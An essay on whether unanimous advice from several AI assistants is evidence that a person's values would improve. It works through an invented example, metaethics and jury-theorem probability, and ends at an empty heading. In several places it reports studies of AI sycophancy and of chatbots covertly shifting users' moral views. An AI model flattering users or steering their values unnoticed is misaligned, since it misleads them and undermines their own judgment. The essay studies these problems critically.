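# Agreement among AI advisors as evidence of moral improvement

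## The argument from agreement

People ask language models what they should value or do, and a model used this way is called an AI advisor. Several companies offer such models, and a person who consults more than one often gets the same answer. If the advisors agree that the person's values should change, does their agreement show that the change would be good? The answer depends partly on moral philosophy, probability, and how the companies build their models.

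Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 6% of these the user asked what to do in their own life. Ethics was one of nine domains, though health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of the total. The researchers could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

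Some users go further and compare systems. In the summer of 2025, a person with no professional background in philosophy put about 120 prompts to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, starting with what an ideal standard for human ethics would be. All four named empathy and care for future generations. The questioner found this hopeful, but then wondered whether the systems had found something true or were echoing shared data. There is some support for this doubt, since only one system brought up economic justice unprompted, but all four included it once the questioner had raised it. A final tally would have shown agreement on economic justice even though the questioner's prompting had produced it.

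Companies have built products on a similar inference. Microsoft's Model Council feature gives one research question to both GPT and Claude models and shows where their reports agree, so that users can choose between them "with higher confidence". The search company Perplexity launched a product of the same name in February 2026. Engelland, in *Why consensus is not verification*, describes how Perplexity's product treats agreement among three models as a sign of confidence, and warns that models may agree because they share blind spots. The claim that a person ought to care more about strangers can't be checked against a source the way a figure in a research report can.

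Suppose Mara cares far more about her relatives than about strangers. She gives her spare money to her brother and cousins and hardly thinks about a famine abroad. She describes this outlook to five AI assistants from five companies, and each advises her to give strangers more weight. Should their agreement persuade her that her values would be better if she did?

Mara and her advisors' unanimity are invented, and the evidence that real models lean this way is indirect. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines how models choose whether to report a crime as the culprit becomes a closer relation. The models predicted that people would shift towards loyalty, but their own decisions continued to favour fairness. Reporting a crime is quite different from sharing out money, though. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Mara's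 question, but the models it covers are now outdated. Its questionnaire measures, on a scale from 1 to 7, support for helping others impartially even at personal cost. Ordinary people averaged 3.65. Of the 14 models that answered consistently, 11 scored higher, one of them 6.14. But GPT-4 scored 3.64, Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.15 and Claude 3 Opus 3.13, so a panel of the stronger models of that time might well have left Mara's priorities unchanged.

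### Where the advice comes from, and what it asks for

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, most of it written by people, and so picks up what people have written about family, charity and duty along with grammar and facts. In post-training, the developer trains the model towards the answers and conduct it wants. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe a common method in which the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its scores as the reward. Developers now often add artificial training text generated from a written statement of the character they are aiming for, such as Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026). Some of this training is very close to Mara's question, since Anthropic reports training Claude on a small set of conversations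 in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. So the advice Mara gets might reflect human writing, a company's wishes, the model's own reasoning, or a mixture, and outsiders can rarely tell which. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports broadly convergent ethical logic across eight systems and attributes some of their shared style to post-training. That attribution is only an inference, because researchers cannot separate the training stages of commercial models by experiment.

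The five assistants recommend a value change, a lasting shift in what a person cares about or how they rank it. This differs from learning a fact. If Mara discovers that the price of her cousin's new phone would pay for a stranger's eye operation, and sends the money to the hospital, she may be acting on values she had all along. Her values have changed if she comes to think that the stranger's sight matters nearly as much as her cousin's would. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. Learning can leave a person's preferences better informed, whereas a change through drift, choice or personal transformation does not make them better informed in any sense. Mara's question is hard because she cannot defend the new ranking simply by pointing to facts she used to lack. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also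 distinguishes preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. To count as moral improvement, a change must be not only permissible but also for the better by some stated standard, and philosophers disagree about the standard.

### Approving of one's own changed values

If Mara tried the new outlook for a year, she would probably be glad of it, but she would be judging the change with the values it gave her. Someone who gives strangers more weight will tend to think it good that she does. If a persuasive uncle had instead brought her to give strangers no weight, she would probably have been glad of that too. Because she would probably approve of either change, her approval does little to show whether she improved, drifted for no particular reason, or was manipulated.

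One experiment shows how little people may notice a chatbot changing their moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for a lower rating whenever the participant's was above five, and for a higher one whenever it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only about half the participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral condition did not change significantly.

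The rule did not depend on which rating was nearer the truth, yet participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The sample was small, and every push was towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people are asked again, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation. Finding a chatbot convincing is also not quite the same as approving of one's own new values. Still, nothing in the participants' experience seems to have distinguished the conversations that were steering them.

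Records of ordinary use fit this picture, though they include no confirmed case like Mara's. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs of harm to users' beliefs, value judgments and actions. People who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI often regretted it immediately. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs continued to hold them. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgment, but they do not find this reassuring, because their method detects harm only if the user recognizes it and mentions it in the same conversation. Someone whose values have shifted may do neither. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for these harms at a higher rate than the baseline.

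Proposals for how AI should advise people run into the same difficulty. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a set of tentative draft norms, suggests that an advisor thinking of reframing someone's decision should ask whether the user would thank it, "either now or in hindsight". That seems a sensible test for advice about a job, but it is circular for a change in values, because in hindsight the user would judge the change by the new values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences, compared with the path they would have taken under some baseline. A cap might protect Mara from a sudden conversion, but she could not use it to judge whether a slow one was for the better.

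This is why a second opinion is appealing. The other assistants have not been through Mara's change and do not judge by her new values, so if they reach the same recommendation from her description alone, their agreement looks like an outside check. But if she waits until she has changed and then asks whether she was right to, they may just repeat her own approval. In its study of guidance, Anthropic found Claude excessively agreeable in 9% of conversations where the user did not push back and in 18% of those where the user did. Its later models were excessively agreeable less often.

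### Four things agreement can mean

"The AIs agree" can describe several situations, and some of them say little about Mara's values.

The assistants may agree on the verdict in a particular case but disagree about the person's priorities. Mara asks whether this month's spare money should go towards her brother's new car or to a hospital abroad, and all five say the hospital. Two of them might add that she is right to put family first, but that her brother's old car runs well.

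They may agree on the direction in which her values should change. In the example, they agree that she should give strangers more weight. This is the kind of agreement that bears on whether the change would be an improvement, and "agreement" on its own will refer to it. Advisors who agree in this way can still reach different verdicts, because they may disagree about how much more weight to give. Two of the five might still send the money to her brother.

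Agreement among the five advisors on a recommendation is separate from agreement on the reasons for it. All five might recommend the same change, but one might appeal to the equal badness of suffering wherever it occurs, another to fairness, and another to the duty of hospitality in Mara's religion. They could also all start from the equal importance of everyone's welfare and still disagree about what Mara should do, because one could conclude that people fare best when families look after their own, so Mara should stay as she is.

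Researchers have found both patterns in real models. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to people and to several models. Three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave matching verdicts in 91% of pairwise comparisons. Their reasons matched less well. On average, 69% of the moral principles cited by either model in a pair were cited by both for everyday wrongdoing, and 48% for questions about duties and excuses. Some of the shortfall comes from the format, which let respondents pick several principles from a list of ten, and the human annotators overlapped even less, at 42% and 27%. In one item, a driver refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three human annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

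Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern, in which verdicts differ and reasons converge, when they questioned 13 models in six languages for *One Model, Many Morals*. A model's judgments often changed with the language. But in the one model whose explanations the researchers examined closely, utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their effects on welfare, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi. This evidence is weaker than the figures on verdicts because another language model labeled the explanations, with a human expert checking 40 of them, and because "utilitarian" is broad enough to cover opposite conclusions.

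Lastly, the people who use the assistants may come to have similar values. This will not happen if Mara and everyone else ignore the five advisors, even if the advisors are unanimous. It might happen even when the advisors disagree, if nearly everybody consults the same one.

### The premises

With agreement on the value change as its starting point, the argument Mara is tempted by runs as follows:

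1. There is a fact about whether giving strangers more weight would improve Mara's values.
2. Each of the five advisors is more likely than not to get this right.
3. The advisors are independent of one another.
4. So their agreement is strong evidence that the change would be an improvement.

We reason the same way about witnesses. If five people with decent eyesight who have never spoken to each other all report that a car was red, it probably was, because otherwise all five would have had to make the same mistake. The argument concludes only that the advisors' agreement is evidence that a change would be a moral improvement. Mara could accept this and still decide that the change would be too demanding for her.

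If there is no fact about moral improvement, the advisors cannot be right or wrong about it, and Mara can learn from their agreement only what they favor. If each advisor is only as accurate as a coin toss, their agreement gives her no evidence either way, and if each is less accurate than that, it is evidence against the change. If the advisors are not independent, because their developers trained them on similar text and towards similar norms, five matching answers may provide little more evidence than one.

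The last of these is the worry that occurred to the questioner in 2025, and probably the one most people would raise. It does not defeat the argument by itself. Five advisors that learned from the same books could still be worth listening to if the books were good, though Mara would have something closer to one good advisor than to five. Whether the books were good is a matter of competence, and competence depends on the first premise, because an advisor can be likely to get Mara's question right only if the question has a right answer.

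## What the advisors would have to be right about

Mara's five assistants can be right about her values only if something makes one answer right. Jury theorems, the mathematical results on when a group of judges is more reliable than a single judge, assume a correct answer that does not depend on how many people vote, how they deliberate or how their votes are combined. Whether a defendant committed the crime, for example, does not depend on anything the jury does. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this assumption the controversial premise of the whole subject. If "better values" just meant "the values most AI advisors recommend", Mara's five could not be mistaken, and their agreement would not be evidence that the values were better in any other sense.

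This requirement does not presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A standard that a society has constructed also meets the requirement, as long as the society constructed it before the judges began. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the trouble in politics is often that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and a vote can be correct on one reading and wrong on the other.

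Mara's question is ambiguous in much the same way. Her values might become better as judged by a moral truth that binds everyone, by her community's standards, or by the standards she would hold after careful reflection. There might also be no fact about whether they are better. The assistants give the same advice in each case, but she could learn quite different things from their agreement.

### Moral truths that hold for everyone

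The argument from agreement works best if there is a truth about how much strangers matter that does not depend on what Mara, her society or her assistants think. The assistants would then be like the witnesses who all reported a red car. It would not be suspicious if they gave the same advice to everyone in Mara's circumstances, since the truth would be the same for all those people.

Philosophers have long offered agreement as a reason to believe in such truths. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* recounts Michael Smith's 1994 argument that moral debate has tended to bring people into agreement over history, and that the best explanation is that they were converging on truths that reason can discover. Huemer (2016) makes a more ambitious case in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. Over many centuries, and faster in the last two, societies across the world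 have turned against slavery, torture and colonization and towards democracy and votes for women. Debunking sceptics hold that our genes and culture gave us our moral beliefs by processes with no tendency to pick out moral truths. If they were right, Huemer replies, it would be a large coincidence that so many separate changes ran in the same liberal direction. He thinks the simpler explanation is that liberalism is correct and that people slowly overcame the biases that had hidden this from them.

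In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit tried to show that the best versions of three rival traditions agree on a set of moral principles. The traditions are Kantianism, consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes) and contractualism (which bases morality on principles that people could not reasonably reject). Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, objects that this leads to a dilemma. If the three remain separate theories that happen to require the same acts, we cannot tell which of them is true. If they have merged into one, there are no longer three theories to reconcile. The same dilemma could apply to Mara's five assistants.

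Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, and asks why. People can come to agree because a speaker is eloquent, because they are afraid of standing out, or because their rulers tax dissenters. Sometimes they only need a common rule and don't much mind which, as a football team needs its players to wear the same color but not any particular one. More and more people also wear the same brands of sneakers, and nobody takes this as evidence of an objective truth about sneakers. Huemer's best answer is that many local accidents could not explain a worldwide trend. But a single social mechanism might. Hassan takes an example from Nietzsche, who held that the ideal of equality spreads because it protects the many people who would be weak without it. Hassan does not defend this history, and claims only that the possibility of such explanations is enough to defeat the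 inference from convergence to realism. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, goes further and argues that the historical record fits antirealism better.

Hassan's claim seems too strong. A rival explanation weakens the evidence only to the extent that it is plausible and accounts for the facts, so its mere possibility does not cancel the evidence. But the rival explanation is much more than a possibility for AI advisors, because their training gives their judgments an obvious common source. Their agreement therefore adds little to whatever support human agreement already gave to realism. Hassan also limits the argument to ordinary people and leaves open what convergence among moral experts would show. Whether Mara's assistants are more like ordinary people or moral experts depends on their competence.

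Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) offers three rival explanations of the liberal trend. Liberal values may have spread in one wave that owed a lot to luck, so that modern values would be less individualistic if China had industrialized first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Or industrial economies may reward liberal societies, in which case the trend could stop once human labor no longer has economic value. Or globalization may press countries to conform, because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely. None of these would give us reason to expect further progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that we are products of the process that led to modern values, so our approval of them is not surprising. Mara's approval of her own changed values was weak evidence for the same reason.

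They are also unimpressed by how much people agree on today. Humanity has done very little moral reflection, so its agreement on the value of health, wealth and autonomy may only show that people's views have not had much chance to diverge. Small differences between those views could become large ones after much more reflection. These goods are also useful for almost any purpose, which hides disagreement about what is good in itself. Someone who thinks well-being consists in pleasure and someone who thinks it consists in getting what one wants can both support a vaccination campaign. They would disagree if technology let people redesign their lives entirely around one or the other.

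Mara's assistants fit this image uncomfortably well. They were all trained on much the same body of human writing, and a conversation about her spare money doesn't move their views far from it. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had very different origins. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that readers who find moral realism confused should ask instead whether humans, aliens and AIs would converge under good conditions. Today's assistants can't test this, because their starting point is so close to ours.

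Moral truth would not guarantee convergence either. The Forethought essay argues that a correct morality, if there is one, would probably strike most people as very strange. If moral beliefs motivate people to act, some will avoid learning the truth. If moral beliefs don't motivate them, people may learn the truth and carry on as before. There is reason to doubt the advisors as well as their users, because developers who train models towards answers that people like are unlikely to reward a truth that people find alien. Five models could easily agree on something more palatable.

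### Truths that do not fit together

Realists usually expect moral truths to be consistent with one another. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) doubts that they are, and his reasons affect what a panel of models could be good at. Queloz starts from the hope of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that truths form a connected web that lies do not fit into. If so, a model could in principle fill gaps and correct errors in its training data by working out what fits. Queloz compares this to the work of a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. Eventually the story will contradict something the detective has established beyond doubt, because all the facts of the case have to be consistent. Mara could catch a factual error shared by five assistants in the same way.

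Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that there are many distinct values, that some of them conflict by their nature, and that no common scale or general rule settles the conflicts. On this view, truths about values need not form a system. If two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false. But suppose Mara cannot afford both to pay for a stranger's operation and to help her brother. A pluralist will say it may be true that she ought to do each, and that whichever she does, she will regret not doing the other. A clash between the assistants' advice and her firmest convictions about family therefore need not reveal a mistake on either side, so the detective's method no longer works.

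All five assistants could then be right that strangers have a claim on Mara, but how much weight to give it would still be an open question. Queloz draws on Ruth Chang's account of hard choices, in which two options are "on a par" when each is better in some respects and neither is better overall, yet it would be a mistake to choose by tossing a coin. If Mara's present priorities and the recommended ones are on a par, the change would be neither an improvement nor a decline, and a unanimous panel that called it an improvement would be wrong. She would have to decide which considerations matter most to her, and Queloz argues that nobody can do this for her. Even if she resolved to obey an assistant with an excellent record, she would still have to ask herself when and how to act.

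The argument depends on pluralism, which utilitarians reject because they think every value comes down to welfare. The argument is also mainly about whether models can go beyond their training data, and there may be few gaps to fill in Mara's case because people have been writing about family and strangers for thousands of years. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes the diagnosis and traces the difficulty to the design of current models, which it describes as indifferent to whether truths fit together in any subject. If so, a better design might remove the difficulty. But Queloz observes that models are getting better at inference in subjects where truths do fit together, which is easier to explain if the difficulty lies in ethics.

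### Standards a society has already made

Perhaps values are better when they fit the standards a society has worked out for living together. The assistants' agreement would then be evidence about Mara's society, and they would have a fairly good claim to be competent judges of it, since they have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people praise, blame and argue about generosity. It would also matter less that they had read the same books, because books are a good source on customs.

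On this reading, it is a problem if the assistants are more impartial than the people around Mara. In the questionnaire study described earlier, most of the models that gave consistent answers favored impartial help more than ordinary people did. A realist could take the difference as a sign of insight, but if the society's own standard decides the matter, it looks more like an error. However, people's questionnaire answers may not reflect the standard they hold one another to.

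The assistants would also have to be right about which community's standards apply to Mara. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) borrows an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty and describes human society as a patchwork of communities whose norms differ and go on differing. In one community fairness means equal shares, and in others it means shares according to need, effort or rank. Conventions, courts and habits of compromise hold these communities together without agreement on fundamental values. If Mara's relatives belong to a community that expects anyone with spare money to support their cousins, and her colleagues to one that admires gifts to distant strangers, the assistants may not be able to tell from her description of her outlook which standard applies to her.

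Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace with a different one and still get a consistent geometry. As evidence against it, they note that many disagreements persist when people have more education, information and time to think. This doesn't show that ideal reasoners would disagree, since nobody has ever reasoned under ideal conditions, and Leibo and colleagues themselves treat the direction of humanity's long conversation as something to study. But if they are right about people, information and careful thought probably don't fully explain why five assistants would agree about what people owe to family and to strangers, since well-informed people still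 disagree about it.

The standard for judging the advice must also exist before the advice is given. Suppose assistants urge millions of people to care more about strangers, and social norms shift as a result. Later assistants that give the same advice will be correct by the new norms, but only because earlier assistants helped create those norms. The condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry would no longer hold, because the advisors would be helping to determine the answer they were supposed to find.

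### What Mara would value on reflection

Many philosophers who reject independent moral truths still think that a person can be mistaken about what to value. On one view, a change improves Mara's values if it brings them closer to what she would value after ideal reflection, with full information, no contradictions and as much time as she needed. Her question would then have a right answer, but that answer would be a fact about Mara rather than an independent moral truth.

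Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such facts to vary widely between people. If no objectively correct way of reflecting exists, people have to choose how to reflect, and their choices will differ. They will differ over whether to trust first intuitions or simple principles, and over whether to accept a conclusion far from where they began or take the distance as a sign that something went wrong. But the Forethought essay is about whether people would agree on the best possible future, which takes far more precision than Mara's question does. Two people could disagree about which experiences are the most valuable and still both conclude that Mara should think more about a famine.

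Still, love for particular people is one of the concerns that reflection is most likely to challenge. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present who suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests any special importance. Mara might well refuse to act on such a conclusion now. If the standard includes how she wants to reflect, her refusal could change the right answer.

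What uniform advice shows also depends on whether the target differs between users. Two other people might share Mara's priorities for different reasons. Ines puts relatives first because of a religious duty to kin that she has studied for decades, and Tomas does so because he believes that loving a few people well is what makes a life worthwhile. Mara has never thought about it. If there is one moral truth for everyone, the assistants might be right to give all three the same advice. But if the target is what each of them would value on reflection, giving the same advice to people who start from such different values is evidence that the assistants are not basing their advice on that target. This evidence is not conclusive, because all three might come to value the same things on reflection.

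Advice that is the same for everyone can be right most of the time without being evidence about Mara in particular. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people with her priorities would give strangers more weight after ideal reflection (the figure is invented). An assistant that recommends this change to everyone is more likely than not to be right, as the argument from agreement requires, but it would give the same advice to the other 30. Its likelihood ratio, the probability of the advice if the change would be an improvement divided by its probability if not, is therefore 1. If Mara already knew the 70% figure, she should still put the chance that the change would be an improvement for her at 70% after hearing from one such assistant, or from five. The advice could help her only if she didn't know how common it is for people like her to change their minds. Varying the user's starting values is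 thus a practical way to test whether assistants respond to the person at all.

Even for one user, it can be hard to say what an advisor should aim for. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, compares generic advisors, which apply a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, with personalised advisors, which aim to help people live better by their own lights. Lang prefers personalised advisors, and imagines a system that models both the user as they are and the person they hope to become, then gives the advice most likely to bring the two closer. But people's hopes may be vague or contradictory, and they change. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor could "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and keep adjusting to whatever the user now aspires to.

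Suppose Mara once told an assistant that she wanted to become more generous to strangers. When it reminds her of this, she answers that she doesn't want to be that sort of person. The assistant may have misunderstood her, she may have changed, or she may still have the aspiration and be disowning it because it has turned out to be demanding. Lang admits that a real change and an excuse can look so alike in conversation that telling them apart seems almost hopeless. Agreement among several assistants would not help if they had all judged by what she used to want, or had all followed her latest mood.

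Neither extreme leaves a usable standard of improvement. An advisor that always held to Mara's original values would have to treat every departure from them as a loss. One that always followed her latest values would approve of anything she came to think, including anything it had talked her into, so the standard would depend on the advice. Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which advisor and user owe each other reasons, and the advisor asks for a fuller justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. This might well help Mara notice that she was making excuses, but it does not fully free the standard from the advice, since discussing her aspirations may also change them. Queloz stresses that such decisions are personal, which Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, takes as a reason not to build personalised moral advisors.

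If Mara wants the five assistants' agreement to count as evidence about her considered values, she would do better to decide what counts as "considered" before she asks them. She could write down which of her present commitments she is willing to question and what kind of reflection she would trust, and give all five the same description.

### No fact at all

Moral judgments may express attitudes without describing anything, or they may be attempts to describe moral facts that do not exist. Either way, Mara would learn only what the assistants favor by counting their answers. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, regards the ethics of current AI systems as an extension of their designers' ethics, because engineers decide which values their products follow. On that account, five matching answers would show that five companies have similar values. This is probably too simple, since the models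 also learn from text by many people outside the companies, and Lu grants that designers often cannot predict what their systems will do.

Mara may not be sure that there is a moral fact about the change. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that there is none, she cannot be more than 60% confident that the change would be an improvement, however competent and independent the assistants are. Their agreement could raise that limit only if it were evidence that moral facts exist, but the human writing they learned from and the training their developers gave them explain the agreement well enough without such facts.

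The assistants could still be useful to her if there were no moral facts. They might all tell her that the famine is much worse than she thought, or that she condemns a rich neighbor for ignoring it while ignoring it herself. These claims can be true or false, and the assistants' agreement can be evidence for them. If she gave more to strangers as a result, she would be acting on better information or removing an inconsistency, and she could value both without believing her new priorities were closer to a moral truth.

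## How much independent agreement would show

Suppose there is a fact about whether giving strangers more weight would improve Mara's values by her chosen standard, and that her five advisors are independent. The value of their agreement as evidence then depends on their competence, p, each advisor's probability of answering correctly.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict than a smaller one. As the group grows, that likelihood approaches 1.

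If two advisors join a first, and each has p = 0.6, the newcomers change the majority verdict only if both disagree with the first advisor. They correct a wrong verdict with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. Corrections are more likely, so the majority's reliability rises from 0.6 to 0.648. Each further pair helps for the same reason, since two new votes change the verdict only when they reverse a lead of one. A majority of five is right with probability 0.683, and a majority of 101 with probability about 0.98. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct tosses settles near p, which is more than half.

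If p is below one half, the coin favors error, and a very large majority is almost certain to be wrong.

### What Mara should conclude from five matching answers

The probability that a majority of the five will be right, calculated before any of them has answered, is 0.683. Mara already has their answers, so she needs a different number: the probability that the change would be an improvement, given that all five recommended it. List (2004) explains in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that the first kind of probability is useful for judging a voting procedure in general, but a court that has the jury's votes, or a doctor who has a set of test results, needs the second.

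To find it, compare how probable the five answers are in each case. If the change is an improvement, each advisor recommends it with probability p, so all n of them do so with probability pⁿ. If it is not an improvement, an advisor recommends it only by mistake, with probability 1 − p, so all n do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

(p / (1 − p))ⁿ

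Suppose Mara starts with a probability of 0.30 that the change would be an improvement. Her odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43, and she multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. One advisor with p = 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5, which raises her odds to 0.64 and her probability to 0.39. Five unanimous advisors have a ratio of 1.5⁵ = 7.59, which raises her odds to 3.25 and her probability to 0.76. On these assumptions, she should go from doubting that the change would be an improvement to thinking it probably would be.

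The 0.76 differs from the 0.683 because it takes account of Mara's initial doubts and of the vote being unanimous. If she had heard only that most of the five advisors recommended the change, she should have moved from 0.30 to 0.48. She would have reached 0.683 only if she had started at 0.50. List shows that, for a given p and starting point, only the majority's lead over the minority matters. A vote of four to one is as strong evidence as three unanimous advisors and would take Mara to 0.59, while a vote of three to two is only as strong as one advisor's recommendation.

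Small differences in competence have large effects:

| Competence (p) | Likelihood ratio, five unanimous advisors | Mara's probability after one advisor | Mara's probability after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 2.73 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 7.59 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 69.2 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

If Mara wanted to be 95% sure before changing something as lasting as her values, she would need five unanimous advisors at p = 0.7, ten at p = 0.6, and nineteen at p = 0.55. At p = 0.4, unanimity is evidence against the change, and the more advisors recommend it, the more she should doubt it.

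Mara doesn't know p, and her uncertainty about it also weakens the evidence. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that all five advisors have a competence of 0.6 and a 20% chance that they all have a competence of 0.4. Their unanimity should then raise her probability that the change is good only to 0.54. If she has no idea whether the advisors are good and thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it should leave her probability at 0.30, because good advisors are as likely to agree in recommending a good change as bad advisors are to agree in recommending a bad one.

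The formula also assumes that the advisors are equally reliable about good and bad changes. List shows that without this assumption, the ratio for a unanimous panel is the probability that an advisor recommends a good change divided by the probability that it recommends a bad one, raised to the power n. Advisors that recommend 90% of good changes and 70% of bad ones are right 60% of the time if good and bad changes are equally common, yet five of them agreeing would raise Mara's probability only to 0.60. Reluctant advisors, which recommend 30% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, are right just as often, but five of them would raise it to 0.99. So Mara should want to know how readily her advisors recommend giving more to strangers, as well as how often they are right.

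### Whether people like the advice

The best-known evidence on whether p is above one half on questions about values comes from experiments in which people rate moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them, and they preferred GPT-4's to those of undergraduates. Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison, testing GPT-4o against The Ethicist, the New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people in that experiment rated the model's advice above the columnist's on measures including trustworthiness and correctness.

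Meincke and colleagues wanted to know whether people with more knowledge of ethics would agree. They gave GPT-4 one example of Appiah's writing to imitate and had it answer 20 dilemmas from his column. Laypeople, MBA students and a small panel of academics and clergy rated the model's answers and Appiah's about equally useful. When participants had to choose between the two without knowing the source, they chose the model's answer 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

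These results are impressive for a model that is now several generations old, but they measure how good the advice seems. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the models' advantage to the way they write. People's preferences also depended on whether they knew the source, which does not affect whether the advice is correct. In a second experiment with 642 participants, Meincke and colleagues found that people preferred the model's advice in 53.7% of choices when they did not know who had written it, and in 46.8% when they did.

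People also seem to think better of advisors who agree with them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another participant. Participants rated the model as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors. But the model endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors, and people who felt an advisor had sided with them tended to find it less manipulative.

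If assistants usually endorse whatever a user already does, they are reluctant to recommend change, so Mara might learn a good deal when all five tell her to change. But if her description hinted that she felt guilty about ignoring the famine, the same habit could lead them to recommend the change whether or not it was good.

High ratings would be better evidence if the raters were good judges of moral advice. Recognizing a good argument is often easier than thinking of one, so the ratings are probably some evidence. But people who could reliably tell which advice was correct would need an advisor much less.

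### Scoring verdicts against an answer key

The obvious alternative is to give models moral questions with known answers and count how many they get right. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical abilities of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Researchers assessed whether a judgment was reasonable, meaning within an acceptable range even if it didn't match the reference answer, in only 10.

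Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most of these reference answers should be called "ground truth". Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they hold that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. Researchers can still combine many people's opinions into one answer, but the answer depends on the method they use, and the combined judgments may contradict one another.

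One can accept this criticism and still think there is a fact about Mara's values, since reasonable people disagree about many questions that have right answers. But nobody can determine the right answer from a survey, so a model's score measures how often it agrees with the people surveyed. If a model were more impartial than those people because it had understood something they had missed, that would lower its score.

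Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to test whether models give adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike and make only reasonable mistakes. Mara should want her five advisors to pass such tests, which could expose a bad one. But passing would not establish that p is above one half. Two advisors could both pass and give her opposite advice, and at least one of them would be wrong if there is a fact about whether the change is an improvement.

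### Ordinary moral questions and Mara's question

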